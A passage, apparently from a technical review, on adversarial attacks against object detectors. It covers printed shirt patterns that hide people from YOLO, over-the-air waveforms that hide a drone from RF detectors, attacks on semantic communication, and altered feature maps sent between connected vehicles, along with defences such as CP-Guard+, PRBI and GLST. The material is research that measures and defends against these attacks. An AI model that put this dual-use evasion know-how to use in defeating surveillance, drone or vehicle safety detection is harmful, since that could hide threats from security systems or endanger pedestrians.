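|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard control | – | 0% | 0.83 |
| Optimised at 20% of the box | 35 × 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |
| Optimised at 20% of the box | 25 × 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |
| Optimised at 30% of the box | 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| Optimised at 30% of the box | 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |

For the patch optimised at 30 per cent, the smaller print has 54 per cent of the larger print's area and 51 per cent of its success rate, which fits his argument. However, two patches of the same printed size succeeded in 43 and 0 per cent of frames, so area cannot explain why one pattern works and another does not, although it can strengthen a pattern that already works.

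Niederhut's next design covered a whole shirt with copies of one square, each eight centimetres wide. The optimisation adjusted only this square, so the full pattern is large but simple to describe. YOLOv2 missed the person in 89 per cent of frames, but YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detected the person in every frame. A similar shirt made for YOLOv3 hid the person from YOLOv3 in every frame and from YOLOv2 in 53 per cent, but never from Faster R-CNN. Since the covered area was similar each time, the differences must come from how well the pattern suits the detector.

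He then compressed or shrank the frames of the YOLOv2 shirt:

| Processing | Frames with the person missed |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 83% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 82% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 74% |
| Half width and height | 79% |
| Quarter width and height | 7% |

Niederhut's text gives the greatest loss from JPEG as 9 percentage points, but his table shows 15. The pattern evidently does not depend on faint fine detail. The sudden drop at quarter size may be due to the detector's input size. The original frames were 1,920 pixels wide, and Wu and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on pictures resized to 640 by 640. If Niederhut's detector worked at a similar size, halving the frames to 960 pixels would have removed mostly detail that the detector discards anyway, while frames 480 pixels wide would contain less detail than it normally receives. If so, the pattern depends on detail just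 coarse enough to survive the detector's own resizing.

The frames within each clip are nearly identical, so 200 of them are far weaker evidence than 200 separate photographs. Niederhut also printed Wu and colleagues' pattern from a screenshot of their paper. The print did not hide the person from any of the three detectors, although it lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence from 0.98 to 0.73. He suggests that images in published papers are often reduced in size, and his own resizing result makes it plausible that this damaged the copy. The failure therefore does not refute the original results.

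### Compression tests from 2025 and 2026

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested how well whole-image perturbations survive JPEG compression. They attacked only an image classifier, ResNet152V2, trying to make it label photographs of cats as dogs. The attacks could use the model's scores but not its weights. They counted a perturbation as surviving if compression lowered the score for "dog" by less than 0.05. By that measure, 18.7 per cent of perturbations survived for their own method, ECLIPSE, which blurs its changes, and 15.3 per cent for Square Attack, which alters whole squares. For two versions of SimBA, which builds up many small changes, the figures were 2.0 and 1.3 per cent.

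The researchers suggest that coarser perturbations survive better. The SimBA version with the lowest survival rate doesn't fit this explanation well, because it mainly changes low frequencies, which JPEG preserves best. How far the score exceeds the threshold may also matter. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, and its median loss was 0.15, so compression could leave many images below the threshold even though most of the perturbation survived.

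In *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026), Liang and Pun tested detectors with faint whole-image perturbations made against YOLOv5. The averages they report match those for ten detectors, including YOLOv12 and RT-DETR. The mAP on clean images was 40.2 per cent. One attack lowered it to 12.2, and JPEG compression at quality 90 raised it only to 13.1. Their improved version of that attack lowered it to 2.9, and JPEG raised it to 3.4.

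This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that single-image perturbations are fragile. Liang and Pun's perturbations change each pixel by up to 10 levels out of 255, enough for many of the waves to survive the small rounding steps of JPEG quality 90. The attacks also average over random transformations of the image, which favours changes that do not depend on exact pixel positions. Liang and Pun did not compress the clean photographs, so JPEG's own effect on accuracy is unknown.

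*BadDet+* (2026) covers a wider range of quality settings on two detectors, FCOS and DINO. No setting substantially weakened the attack without seriously harming ordinary detection. However, the attack is a backdoor, in which someone has trained the detector to respond to a chosen trigger. The trigger may survive because of that training, so the result is weak evidence about patterns optimised against an unaltered detector.

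### Survival and cause

How well a pattern survives compression depends partly on the conditions it was optimised for. *DRIFT* (2026) tested patches against robot-control models, which are not detectors. At JPEG quality 50, a patch optimised without compression made the robot fail in only 2 per cent of cases. Including compression in the optimisation raised the rate to 28.7 per cent with the same model and the same compression. The first patch's low rate therefore reflected how it was optimised, and did not show that the model responds only to detail that JPEG removes.

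As with other simplified versions, a pattern that still works after losing detail does not show that the detail had no effect in the original. If the pattern stops working, it can also be wrong to conclude that the lost detail alone caused the original effect, because the detector reports only scores above a threshold. Suppose a detector gives a person a score of 0.9 and reports scores above 0.4. The coarse shapes in a patch lower the score by 0.3 and its fine texture lowers it by another 0.3, so the score falls to 0.3 and the detector misses the person. A blurred photograph keeps only the coarse shapes, so the score rises to 0.6 and the texture seems to have caused the miss. Removing the coarse shapes instead would also give a score of 0.6, and the shapes would seem to be the cause.

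To find out how much the coarse and fine parts of the patch each contribute, researchers would have to test each part alone, the full patch and a control patch, and record the scores of the discarded boxes as well as the misses. They would also have to pass the control through the same camera and codec, because blur and compression weaken the image of the person as well as the pattern.

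## Adversarial signals sent over radio links

Cameras and codecs remove detail from an adversarial pattern on its way to the detector. A radio link can weaken the pattern, delay it and add noise, and it mixes the pattern with other transmissions. Researchers have studied two settings where this matters. In the first, the detector examines an image of the radio signal, for example to find drones near an airport. In the second, called semantic communication, one neural network encodes a photograph for transmission and another decodes it.

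### From a radio signal to a picture

A digital receiver records a radio signal as a stream of complex numbers. Each number has a size, which gives the strength of the signal, and an angle, the phase, which gives its position in the wave's cycle. A program cuts the stream into short segments and computes how strongly each frequency is present in each one. This is the short-time Fourier transform:

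S(k, m) = Σₙ x(n) · w(n − mR) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x(n) is a sample of the signal, k is the frequency, and m is the segment number. N is the number of samples per segment, R is the step from one segment to the next, and w is a window that fades each segment out at its ends. Each S(k, m) is also a complex number. The program discards its phase, converts its magnitude to decibels, a logarithmic scale, and uses the result as the brightness of one pixel.

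The resulting picture, a spectrogram, has time on one axis and frequency on the other. A burst of transmission appears as a bright bar, and an object detector can draw a box around it. The edges of the box show when the burst began and ended and which frequencies it used.

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) recorded radio signals at 122.88 million samples per second and turned them into pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel covers 8.3 microseconds and 120 kilohertz, and the whole picture covers 8.5 milliseconds. The detectors take colour photographs as input, so the researchers copied the picture into all three colour channels.

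### Noise, fading and timing

When someone transmits a perturbation δ at the same time as another signal x, the receiver gets

r = h₁x + h₂δ + n

where n is noise, and the complex numbers h₁ and h₂ describe the two paths through the air. Each path changes the strength and phase of its signal. Reflections from walls and the ground arrive at slightly different times and can reinforce or cancel one another, an effect that engineers call fading.

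Phase affects the spectrogram even though the picture leaves it out, because the two signals combine before the program discards it. If their strengths in one pixel are A and B, and φ is the angle between them, then

|S|² = A² + B² + 2AB cos φ

Suppose the signal's strength, A, is 1 and the perturbation's strength, B, is 0.3. If the perturbation arrives exactly out of phase with the signal, the combined strength is 0.7. If fading shifts the perturbation's phase by 90 degrees, the strength is 1.04, so a pixel that should have become darker becomes slightly brighter. If fading halves the perturbation instead, the strength is 0.85. A small delay can also shift the phase by 90 degrees. At a frequency 10 megahertz from the centre of the band, this takes 25 nanoseconds, or about three samples at the rate Gazit and colleagues used. Noise adds a random complex number to every pixel and is most visible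 in dark areas.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, wrote that it was unclear whether adversarial radio signals keep their effect after transmission. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, tested this in simulation on a classifier that identifies how a signal encodes its data. At low power, a perturbation computed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect, because fading had changed its strength and phase. A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel also failed to fool a receiver with a different channel. When a perturbation fails over the air, the channel may therefore be the reason, and the model may still be sensitive to the original pattern.

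### Hiding one drone from five detectors

*Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a YOLOv5 detector that finds signals in spectrograms. The perturbation lowered the detector's mAP from 0.815 to 0.534, while random noise of the same strength left it at 0.82. This earlier work contradicts Gazit and colleagues' statement that all previous adversarial research on radio signals targeted classifiers. It used only stored files, however, so their claim to the first physical attack on such a detector still stands.

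Gazit and colleagues recorded signals from four drone models and trained five detectors to find those signals. They then optimised a short waveform to lower the detectors' scores for one drone without changing their scores for the others. They used the same waveform for every recording and repeated it continuously. During optimisation, they shifted it randomly in time so that it would not need to be synchronised with the drone. In the digital tests, its average power was a tenth of the drone signal's.

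The table gives the average precision for the target drone, a Mavic 2 Zoom, when the researchers added the waveform to recordings. The "copies" are detectors they trained on separate data.

| Perturbation | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random noise | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Made for this detector | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
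| Made on a copy of the same design | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Made on copies of all five designs | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Made on copies of the other four designs | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The noise control rules out added power as the cause. The perturbations were selective. For the other three drones, mAP was 0.96 to 0.99 without a perturbation, 0.81 to 0.96 with one made for the detector, and 0.92 to 0.98 with one made on copies of it.

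The last row shows transfer to designs not used in the optimisation. Measured relative to noise, these perturbations had between 35 per cent (YOLOv8) and 65 per cent (YOLOv9) of the effect of a perturbation made for the target detector. On YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, they did more damage than a perturbation made on a single copy of the same design, slightly more in one case and much more in the other. This contradicts Gazit and colleagues' statement that average precision stayed highest when the design was unseen. Optimising against several detectors seems to matter about as much as knowing the design.

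The results for the other drones vary widely, although the paper also describes them as consistent. With perturbations made on copies of all five designs, the average precision for the Matrice 600 was 0.03 on YOLOv11 and 0.80 on YOLOv8. For the Mavic Pro it was still 0.90 on YOLOv5 and 0.92 on Faster R-CNN, so the perturbations probably had very little effect there. The paper does not give separate unperturbed scores for these drones.

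### Over-the-air results

For the physical test, the researchers transmitted the perturbation made on copies of all five designs while the drones were sending their own signals. They counted a signal as missed if no box with a confidence of at least 0.4 overlapped it by half or more. Each cell gives the percentage of signals missed with the perturbation off, then on. The target is the Mavic 2 Zoom.

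| Detector | Target, 3 m | Target, 5 m | Target, 7 m | Others, 3 m | Others, 5 m | Others, 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7 → 100 | 0.9 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 3.6 → 6.8 | 3.3 → 6.5 | 2.1 → 6.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 3.6 → 5.8 | 11.0 → 13.6 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 5.2 → 100 | 9.6 → 100 | 2.3 → 3.4 | 1.7 → 12.3 | 1.1 → 5.7 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 5.2 → 5.1 | 3.9 → 16.0 | 12.3 → 18.3 |
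| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 → 90.3 | 2.9 → 90.7 | 7.6 → 87.5 | 14.7 → 6.9 | 9.4 → 3.7 | 11.0 → 3.3 |

The detectors rarely found the target drone but still found most of the other signals. The largest rise in the miss rate for the other drones was 12.1 percentage points, for YOLOv11 at five metres. Faster R-CNN's miss rate for the other drones fell by up to 7.8 points with the perturbation on. Differences of a few points may therefore come from variation between the recordings, which the researchers made one after the other and could not repeat exactly.

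The perturbation looks stronger over the air than in the files, which is the opposite of what usually happened with printed patches. Part of the reason may be that the two tests use different measures. Average precision depends only on how the boxes rank, whereas the physical test excludes every box that scores below 0.4. If most of YOLOv5's scores for the drone fell just below that threshold, it could have an average precision of 0.34 in the files and still miss every signal over the air. Publishing the scores would show whether this happened.

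The physical test also lacks the noise control that made the digital test convincing. Transmitting plain noise at the same power from the same antenna would have shown how many misses a second transmitter causes by itself. The researchers adjusted the transmitter to match the perturbation strength in the digital tests. If they did so at each distance, readers can learn little from the results at the three distances about how the effect weakens with range. The researchers say precise annotations were unavailable for these recordings but do not explain which boxes they used to measure overlap.

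Since the optimisation used all five designs, the physical results show transfer to new weights and training data but leave transfer to an unfamiliar design untested. Gazit and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, limited to an office, fixed distances and drones that were switched on but idle.

### What an inspector can learn from a spectrogram

A spectrogram shows when and at which frequencies a perturbation adds energy, and whether it overlaps the bursts that the detector missed. A person can often still see those bursts as bars. Subtracting the clean spectrogram from the perturbed one does not isolate the perturbation, because the result in each pixel depends on the phase angle between the two signals. Even an approximate subtraction is impossible over the air, since timing and phase differ between any two recordings.

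Many different waveforms also produce the same spectrogram. Gazit and colleagues used segments that do not overlap, so multiplying every sample in one segment by −1 would change the signal but not the spectrogram. Li and colleagues had to save the original phase to turn a perturbed spectrogram back into a signal. Even without a perturbation, the recovered signal had an average error of 4.7 per cent. A 2 per cent change to the spectrogram changed the signal by about 10 per cent, including that error. A pattern that an analyst identifies in a spectrogram is therefore only an approximate guide to the transmitted waveform.

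The missing phase may matter less for explaining this attack. The waveform had to work on many recordings and at random time shifts, so its effect could not depend on arriving out of phase with the drone's signal. Cos φ averages zero over random angles, so on average the perturbation adds energy instead of cancelling it. Its effect probably comes from the shapes it adds to the picture, which an inspector can see.

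Gazit and colleagues do not test this or any other explanation. They compute no saliency maps and try no reduced versions of the waveform. To find which part of the waveform is responsible, researchers could filter it into separate frequency bands, or silence part of each repetition, and record the scores of the discarded boxes. Each reduced version would need its own noise control of equal power. Researchers can transmit a filtered waveform, unlike an edited spectrogram, so they could run the same test over the air.

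Other measurements can reveal that someone has altered a signal. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, who studied classifiers, warn that the channel destroys some statistics that work for images. They suggest using the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power, which stays the same when the signal weakens by a constant factor, though echoes can alter it. The method worked on large sets of simulated signals but was unreliable on small ones. With 50 signals of the most complex type, it could not separate altered signals from genuine ones. For the simplest type, it wrongly indicated a difference between two sets of genuine signals. Even when the method correctly detects an altered signal, it would not show which part of the signal misleads the model.

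### Semantic communication

A conventional radio system compresses a picture into a string of bits, adds check bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and succeeds if the bits arrive intact. Semantic communication aims to deliver what the receiver needs for a task, such as recognising an intruder. One neural network, the encoder, turns the picture directly into radio symbols, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from what arrives. Engineers train the two together with simulated channel noise between them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, point out that such a system can fail even when packet delivery and bit error rates look normal.

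Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* that semantic communication is vulnerable at several stages. Their encoder sent each picture of a handwritten digit as 40 symbols, and a classifier read the digit from the decoded picture. A perturbation of strength 0.3, added to the picture before encoding, cut the classifier's accuracy to 11 per cent, about the same as random guessing. A perturbation added to the received radio signal also worked at low power, whereas random noise had to be much stronger than the receiver's own noise to work. The most effective attack combined a weaker perturbation of the picture with one of the radio signal.

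The attack probably damaged the pictures as well as their meaning, although Sagduyu and colleagues add that the decoded pictures may still look similar to the originals because the mean squared error was only 0.09. At the same noise level, the error without an attack was 0.019. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a completely black picture would have an error of about 0.11, since most of each digit image is black.

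### The case for greater robustness

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, dispute the common view that neural networks make a radio link more fragile. They consider an attacker who knows the whole system and adds a perturbation to the received signal. Let D\* be the squared error that the attacker wants to cause in the decoded picture, N the number of symbols and σ² the noise power per symbol. G, the decoder's Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the decoder can magnify a change in its input. The attack power ρ must then satisfy

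ρ ≥ (√D\* / G − √(Nσ²))²

Suppose √D\* is 10 and √(Nσ²) is 1. With G = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least (5 − 1)² = 16. A smoother decoder with G = 1 raises this minimum to (10 − 1)² = 81.

The bound assumes that the perturbation is small enough for the decoder to respond almost linearly, and it applies only when the first term in the brackets is larger than the second. The proof also leaves out the error that remains when there is no noise. In effect, it assumes that the decoder would then rebuild every picture perfectly, although the system in the experiments compresses 3,072 colour values into 768 symbols.

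Zhang and colleagues argue that training with a noisy channel forces G to be small. Noise training does limit how much the decoder magnifies changes on average, but an attacker can choose the worst direction. For example, two decoders might each have 100 input directions. The first turns a unit of power in any direction into a unit of squared error. The second turns a unit of power in one direction into 100 units of squared error and does not respond to the other 99 directions. Random noise causes the same average error in both, but an attacker who puts all the power into the sensitive direction causes 100 times as much error in the second. Noise training may well produce a decoder closer to the first, and Kim and colleagues found that adding noise to the training data made their signal classifier more robust. But a decoder with low error under noise could still resemble the second, and Zhang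 and colleagues report no value of G for their trained decoders.

To compare the two kinds of system, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much plain noise would push a classical system's error past D\*. A well-designed attack needs no more power than that, so this figure is an upper limit on the attack power the classical system can withstand. The semantic system is more robust whenever its lower limit is above this figure. However, the calculation stops working once D\* exceeds a level that depends on how compressible the pictures are. Above that level, the inequality behind the formula holds for any amount of noise, so it sets no limit. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the formula's negative value there as a failure of the classical system.

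Their image experiment probably falls in this range. If the images take about 3.4 bits per colour value to encode, which is typical for a good generative model, the critical error is about 0.0001 per colour value. The experiment used 0.03, so its measurements have to be judged without support from the theorem.

| Task | Channel quality | Attack power, classical | Attack power, semantic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
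| Sending CIFAR-10 photographs | 12 dB | 0.0075 | 0.11 | about 14 |
| Sending measurements of the radio channel | 10 dB | 0.031 | 0.5 | about 16 |

Zhang and colleagues developed a separate attack for each kind of system, and each needed less power than the alternative they tested it against. The large ratios partly reflect how classical systems fail. An error-correcting code corrects all errors up to a certain point and then fails, whereas a semantic decoder gets worse gradually. For the photographs, the attacker had to degrade the picture to a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which is very poor quality. A milder target would take less power against the semantic system but about the same against the classical one, so the ratio would shrink. The researchers used one target per task. The classical figure for photographs also comes from a code with only one check bit for every five data bits,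 and a code with more check bits would probably be harder to break.

### Reconciling the results

The two findings are compatible. Sagduyu and colleagues compared optimised perturbations with random noise by counting wrong labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared semantic systems with classical ones by measuring squared error. A semantic system can take 14 times as much power to attack as a classical one and still be far more sensitive to an optimised perturbation than to noise. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the picture, so their results do not cover perturbations added before the encoder.

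In the most recent work, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) caution that a system that resists random channel noise does not necessarily resist optimised perturbations. They test attacks on the picture and on the channel, and measure both picture quality and classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their system uses two encoders and a decoder that estimates how degraded the signal is. Under a multi-step attack on the picture, its accuracy was up to 38 percentage points higher than that of an undefended system.

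None of these experiments on semantic communication includes an object detector, and squared error is a poor substitute for one. For example, an attack might replace a distant person, who fills 0.5 per cent of a picture, with background that differs by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error would be 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125, or a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 dB. That is far better than the 15 dB in the image experiment, even though the attack has removed the person from the picture.

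Researchers who add a detector could find which stage causes it to miss a person by running it on the perturbed picture before encoding, the clean picture after decoding, and the perturbed picture after decoding. If the detector misses the person only in the last picture, the perturbation depends on the encoder and decoder, and an explanation based on the detector alone would be incomplete.

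## Adversarial messages between vehicles

In semantic communication, the sender transmits what a neural network has computed from a photograph. In collaborative perception, connected vehicles can share their sensor data in a similar way to detect objects hidden from their own sensors. However, a vehicle with altered software can send a message that makes another vehicle's detector fail. Radio noise offers little protection, because the sender alters the message before transmission and error correction then delivers it intact. Encryption does not help either, because the sender is a genuine member of the network.

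All the results below concern object detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Most of the data come from driving simulators.

### From several sensors to one list of objects

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, divide collaborative perception into four steps:

1. Each vehicle's encoder turns its lidar readings into a feature map of the surrounding ground as seen from above.
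2. The vehicles send one another their maps, and the receiver shifts and rotates each one to match its own position and heading.
3. The receiver fuses all the maps into one, for example by averaging them.
4. A decoder turns the fused map into boxes, labels and confidence scores.

Sending feature maps is a compromise between sending raw lidar readings, which take up too much bandwidth, and sending finished bounding boxes, which leave out weak evidence that several vehicles could have combined.

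One message can change what the receiver detects. In a simplified case, suppose each location on a map holds a single number, the evidence for an object. The receiver averages its own map with those from two other vehicles and reports an object wherever the average exceeds 0.5. A pedestrian stands behind a parked van. The receiver's own value there is 0.1, and the other vehicles send 0.8 and 0.9, so the average is 0.6 and the receiver reports the pedestrian. If the third vehicle sends −0.6 instead of 0.9, the average drops to 0.1 and the receiver misses the pedestrian. At an empty spot where the other two values are 0, the third vehicle can send 1.8, which raises the average to 0.6 and creates a false object.

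Real messages are much harder to read. In *CP-Guard+*, a map has 32 × 32 locations with 256 numbers each, or 262,144 in total. None of the 256 numbers at a location stands for "pedestrian". Training determines how the numbers combine, and the decoder also takes neighbouring locations into account. Hu and colleagues displayed ordinary and altered maps as pictures and found that they looked almost identical.

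### Ways to reduce a message

The shortest summary is a distance. For vehicle i among N vehicles, a program averages the differences between its map and all the others:

dᵢ = Σⱼ ‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖₁ / (N − 1)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the whole map. LUCIA, an earlier defence, turns such distances into a trust score for each sender.

A residual keeps more detail. The receiver subtracts the incoming map from its own and gets a difference for every location. Alternatively, a network trained on ordinary maps reconstructs the message, and the residual is the reconstruction error. MADE, another earlier defence, uses a reconstruction error as one of its measures. The receiver can also fuse the maps with and without one sender's message and subtract the results. With simple averaging, the difference is (Fⱼ − the mean of the other maps) / N, where Fⱼ is the sender's map and N is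 the total number of maps, so a single message changes the result less in a larger group.

Comparing detected objects is easier for a person to follow, because the result may be as simple as "one pedestrian missing behind the van". The receiver runs its decoder on different selections of maps and matches the resulting boxes, which requires extra computation for every selection.

A map of shared views shows which places the vehicles are able to check. Each vehicle marks every patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown, and the receiver overlays these occupancy maps. CAD, a defence that uses them, looks for places where the maps conflict. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, condense the maps into a graph with a point for each vehicle and a weighted line between each pair. The weight is the mutual information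 between their markings, which in simplified form is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of patches that one vehicle marks a and the other marks b. If each vehicle marks half the patches free and half occupied, I is 1 bit when they agree on every patch, and also when they contradict each other on every patch. If their markings are unrelated, I is 0. A strong link therefore means that one vehicle's markings predict the other's, although Tao and colleagues describe the weight as a measure of agreement.

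### A change at one location

In an invented example, a receiver compares its map with three incoming maps of 100 locations each.

| Message | Difference at each location | Largest difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, similar view | 0.10 at all 100 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Altered at one location | 0.09 at 99, 1.00 at one | 1.00 | 0.099 |
| Honest, with a pedestrian that the receiver cannot see | 0.09 at 99, 1.00 at one | 1.00 | 0.099 |

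The altered message looks slightly more trustworthy than the first honest one when judged by the average. The residual map shows the alteration clearly, as a single bright point on a dim background. But the third message produces the same bright point, even though it is honest and is the kind of message that vehicles share data to receive. A residual map can therefore show where a message differs from what the receiver sees, but it can't show whether the message is false there.

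The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) moves one detected car slightly by changing about 50 of the roughly 140,000 locations in a map. If the difference at each of those 50 locations were ten times the usual difference, the average for the whole map would rise by only 0.3 per cent. LUCIA's trust score, which depends on distances over the whole map, changed by less than 0.02 on average.

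### A classifier for residuals

Hu and colleagues subtract each incoming map from the receiver's own and train a ResNet-50 classifier to label the residual as honest or malicious. An extra loss term gathers honest residuals around one centre and malicious ones around another. Because the method skips the decoder, it is fast, handling about 70 frames per second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC, which checks the objects detected with random selections of vehicles.

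The researchers produced 42,200 labelled messages for training and testing from 9,000 frames of the V2X-Sim driving simulation. They altered messages with four gradient-based methods and with random noise. When each number in a message could change by up to 0.25, the classifier caught 97.4 per cent of altered messages and wrongly flagged 0.09 per cent of unaltered ones. With a limit of 0.1, it caught 82 per cent of altered messages overall, but only 57 per cent of those from a one-step attack and 56 per cent of those with random noise. The paper does not report how much either kind of alteration harms the detector, so it is unclear how much these misses matter.

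The false-alarm rate of 0.09 per cent appears to rest on a single error, because the published rates are consistent with a test of about 1,170 honest messages. At that rate, a vehicle that receives four maps ten times a second would flag an honest one about every 28 seconds. The paper does not report whether neighbouring frames from one drive could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier.

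When the classifier received the two maps side by side instead of their difference, it caught only 62 per cent of altered messages at the 0.25 limit. Hu and colleagues explain that subtraction cancels the shared background and leaves residuals close to zero when the message is unaltered. This can only happen where the vehicles have similar views. Elsewhere, the classifier has to learn which large differences are normal, and what it learns from one simulator and one detector may not apply to others.

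The classifier also has trouble with some attacks that were not in its training data. With the 0.1 limit, leaving the one-step attack out of training reduced the share of that attack's messages it caught from 57 to 29 per cent.

### Comparing objects with the previous frame

*CP-Guard+* relies on the receiver's own map as a reference. An attacker could disturb that too, for instance by aiming a laser at the receiver's lidar. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore use the objects detected in the last trustworthy frame as the reference. They measure similarity as

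J = matched / (objects now + objects before − matched)

In ordinary simulated driving, J stayed near 0.8 from one frame to the next, but under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. Pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI) raises an alarm when J is below 0.35.

After an alarm, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, runs the detector on each group's maps and compares both results with the earlier frame. A group that contains an attacker should fail, and vehicles that never belong to a passing group become suspects. The share of checks that pass also gives an estimate of the number of attackers. With k attackers and a random split, a given group has about a (1/2)ᵏ chance of containing none of them, so if a quarter of the checks pass, k is about log₂ 4, or 2.

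From then on, PRBI splits the vehicles by how suspicious they are instead of at random. It estimates the number of attackers, puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles into one group and puts the rest into a second. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, that group fails and PRBI raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough, the second group passes and PRBI lowers it. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate settles at the true number of attackers if PRBI rounds it down when forming the groups.

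In tests on V2X-Sim with five vehicles, of which one to four were malicious, PRBI identified every attacker. With two attackers it wrongly excluded 6 per cent of the honest vehicles at the standard settings, and between 4 and 11 per cent at others. With other numbers of attackers it excluded no honest vehicles. It needed an average of 2.5 extra detector runs per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and usually settled within five frames. Larger groups take longer, and with 20 vehicles it needed up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames per second, though it leaves out the current suspects in the meantime.

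The similarity measure J falls below the alarm level of 0.35 only when the changes are large. If a scene contains ten objects and everything else matches perfectly, hiding one object lowers J only to 0.9. An attacker would have to hide seven objects, or add 19 false ones, to trigger the alarm. Yu and colleagues accept missing smaller attacks because, in their view, an attack that leaves J high has not significantly affected perception. That reasoning fails if the one missing object is a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

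### Several attackers that resemble one another

Comparing each map with all the others may fail to expose attackers even when most vehicles are honest. Suppose five vehicles share maps. Any two honest maps are 2 units apart because the vehicles see the scene from different places. Altered maps are identical to each other and 3 units from every honest one. With one attacker, the altered map's average distance from the others is 3, and each honest map's is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.25. With two attackers, each altered map's average is (0 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 and each honest map's is (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5, so the attackers look more reliable than the three honest vehicles.

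He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, call this a pseudo-consensus. The attackers in their tests did not coordinate, but each optimised its message against the same detector, which may have led them to similar alterations. The researchers studied Where2comm, a system that saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of a map that seem useful for detection. They mainly tested Pretend Benign, an existing attack that concentrates on places where the receiver is uncertain and keeps the rest of the message looking normal.

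GLST calculates three trust scores for each sender:

- The global score compares whole maps, as in the distance formula above.
- The local score measures residuals at three scales, but only where the receiver's own map responds strongly and its detector is still unsure. In groups of up to three vehicles, the residual is the difference from the receiver's map. In larger groups, it is the difference from an average of all the maps, weighted by the global score. It combines the average residual with a high percentile, to reduce the chance that a few large differences disappear in the average.
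- The structural score measures how closely the pattern in those places matches the receiver's own.

The overall trust is 0.3 × global + 0.5 × local + 0.2 × structural. GLST keeps every map but gives less trusted ones less weight in the fusion. In the example with 100 locations, averaging over only ten, including the altered one, would raise the altered message's average difference from 0.099 to 0.18, while the first honest message's would stay at 0.10.

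The researchers tested GLST on OPV2V, a collection of 70 simulated driving scenarios. The table gives AP for vehicles under Pretend Benign at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Without an attack or a defence, AP was 0.91.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
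| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but almost useless against two, as expected from the distance example. With two attackers, it assigned an average trust of 0.68 to honest vehicles and 0.62 to attackers, while GLST assigned 0.32 and 0.02. The paper does not explain why ROBOSAC did better against two attackers than against one.

He and colleagues do not report how often GLST trusts the wrong vehicle, or how it performs when all vehicles are honest. The second result would be useful because the structural score always penalises vehicles for differing from the receiver, as does the local score in groups of up to three vehicles. The local and structural scores also ignore places where the receiver's own map is nearly blank. If an attacker changed nothing except a spot that the receiver cannot see, only the global score could change, and the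 invented example shows how little a single location affects an average.

### Recovered detection quality

The next table compares AP at the same threshold. The last column shows the share of lost AP that each defence recovered, calculated as (AP with defence − AP under attack) / (AP without attack − AP under attack). The first two rows are averages over three gradient-based attacks.

| Test | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Loss recovered |
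|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Guard+, one attacker, 0.25 limit | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 85% |
| PRBI, two of five vehicles malicious | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 84% |
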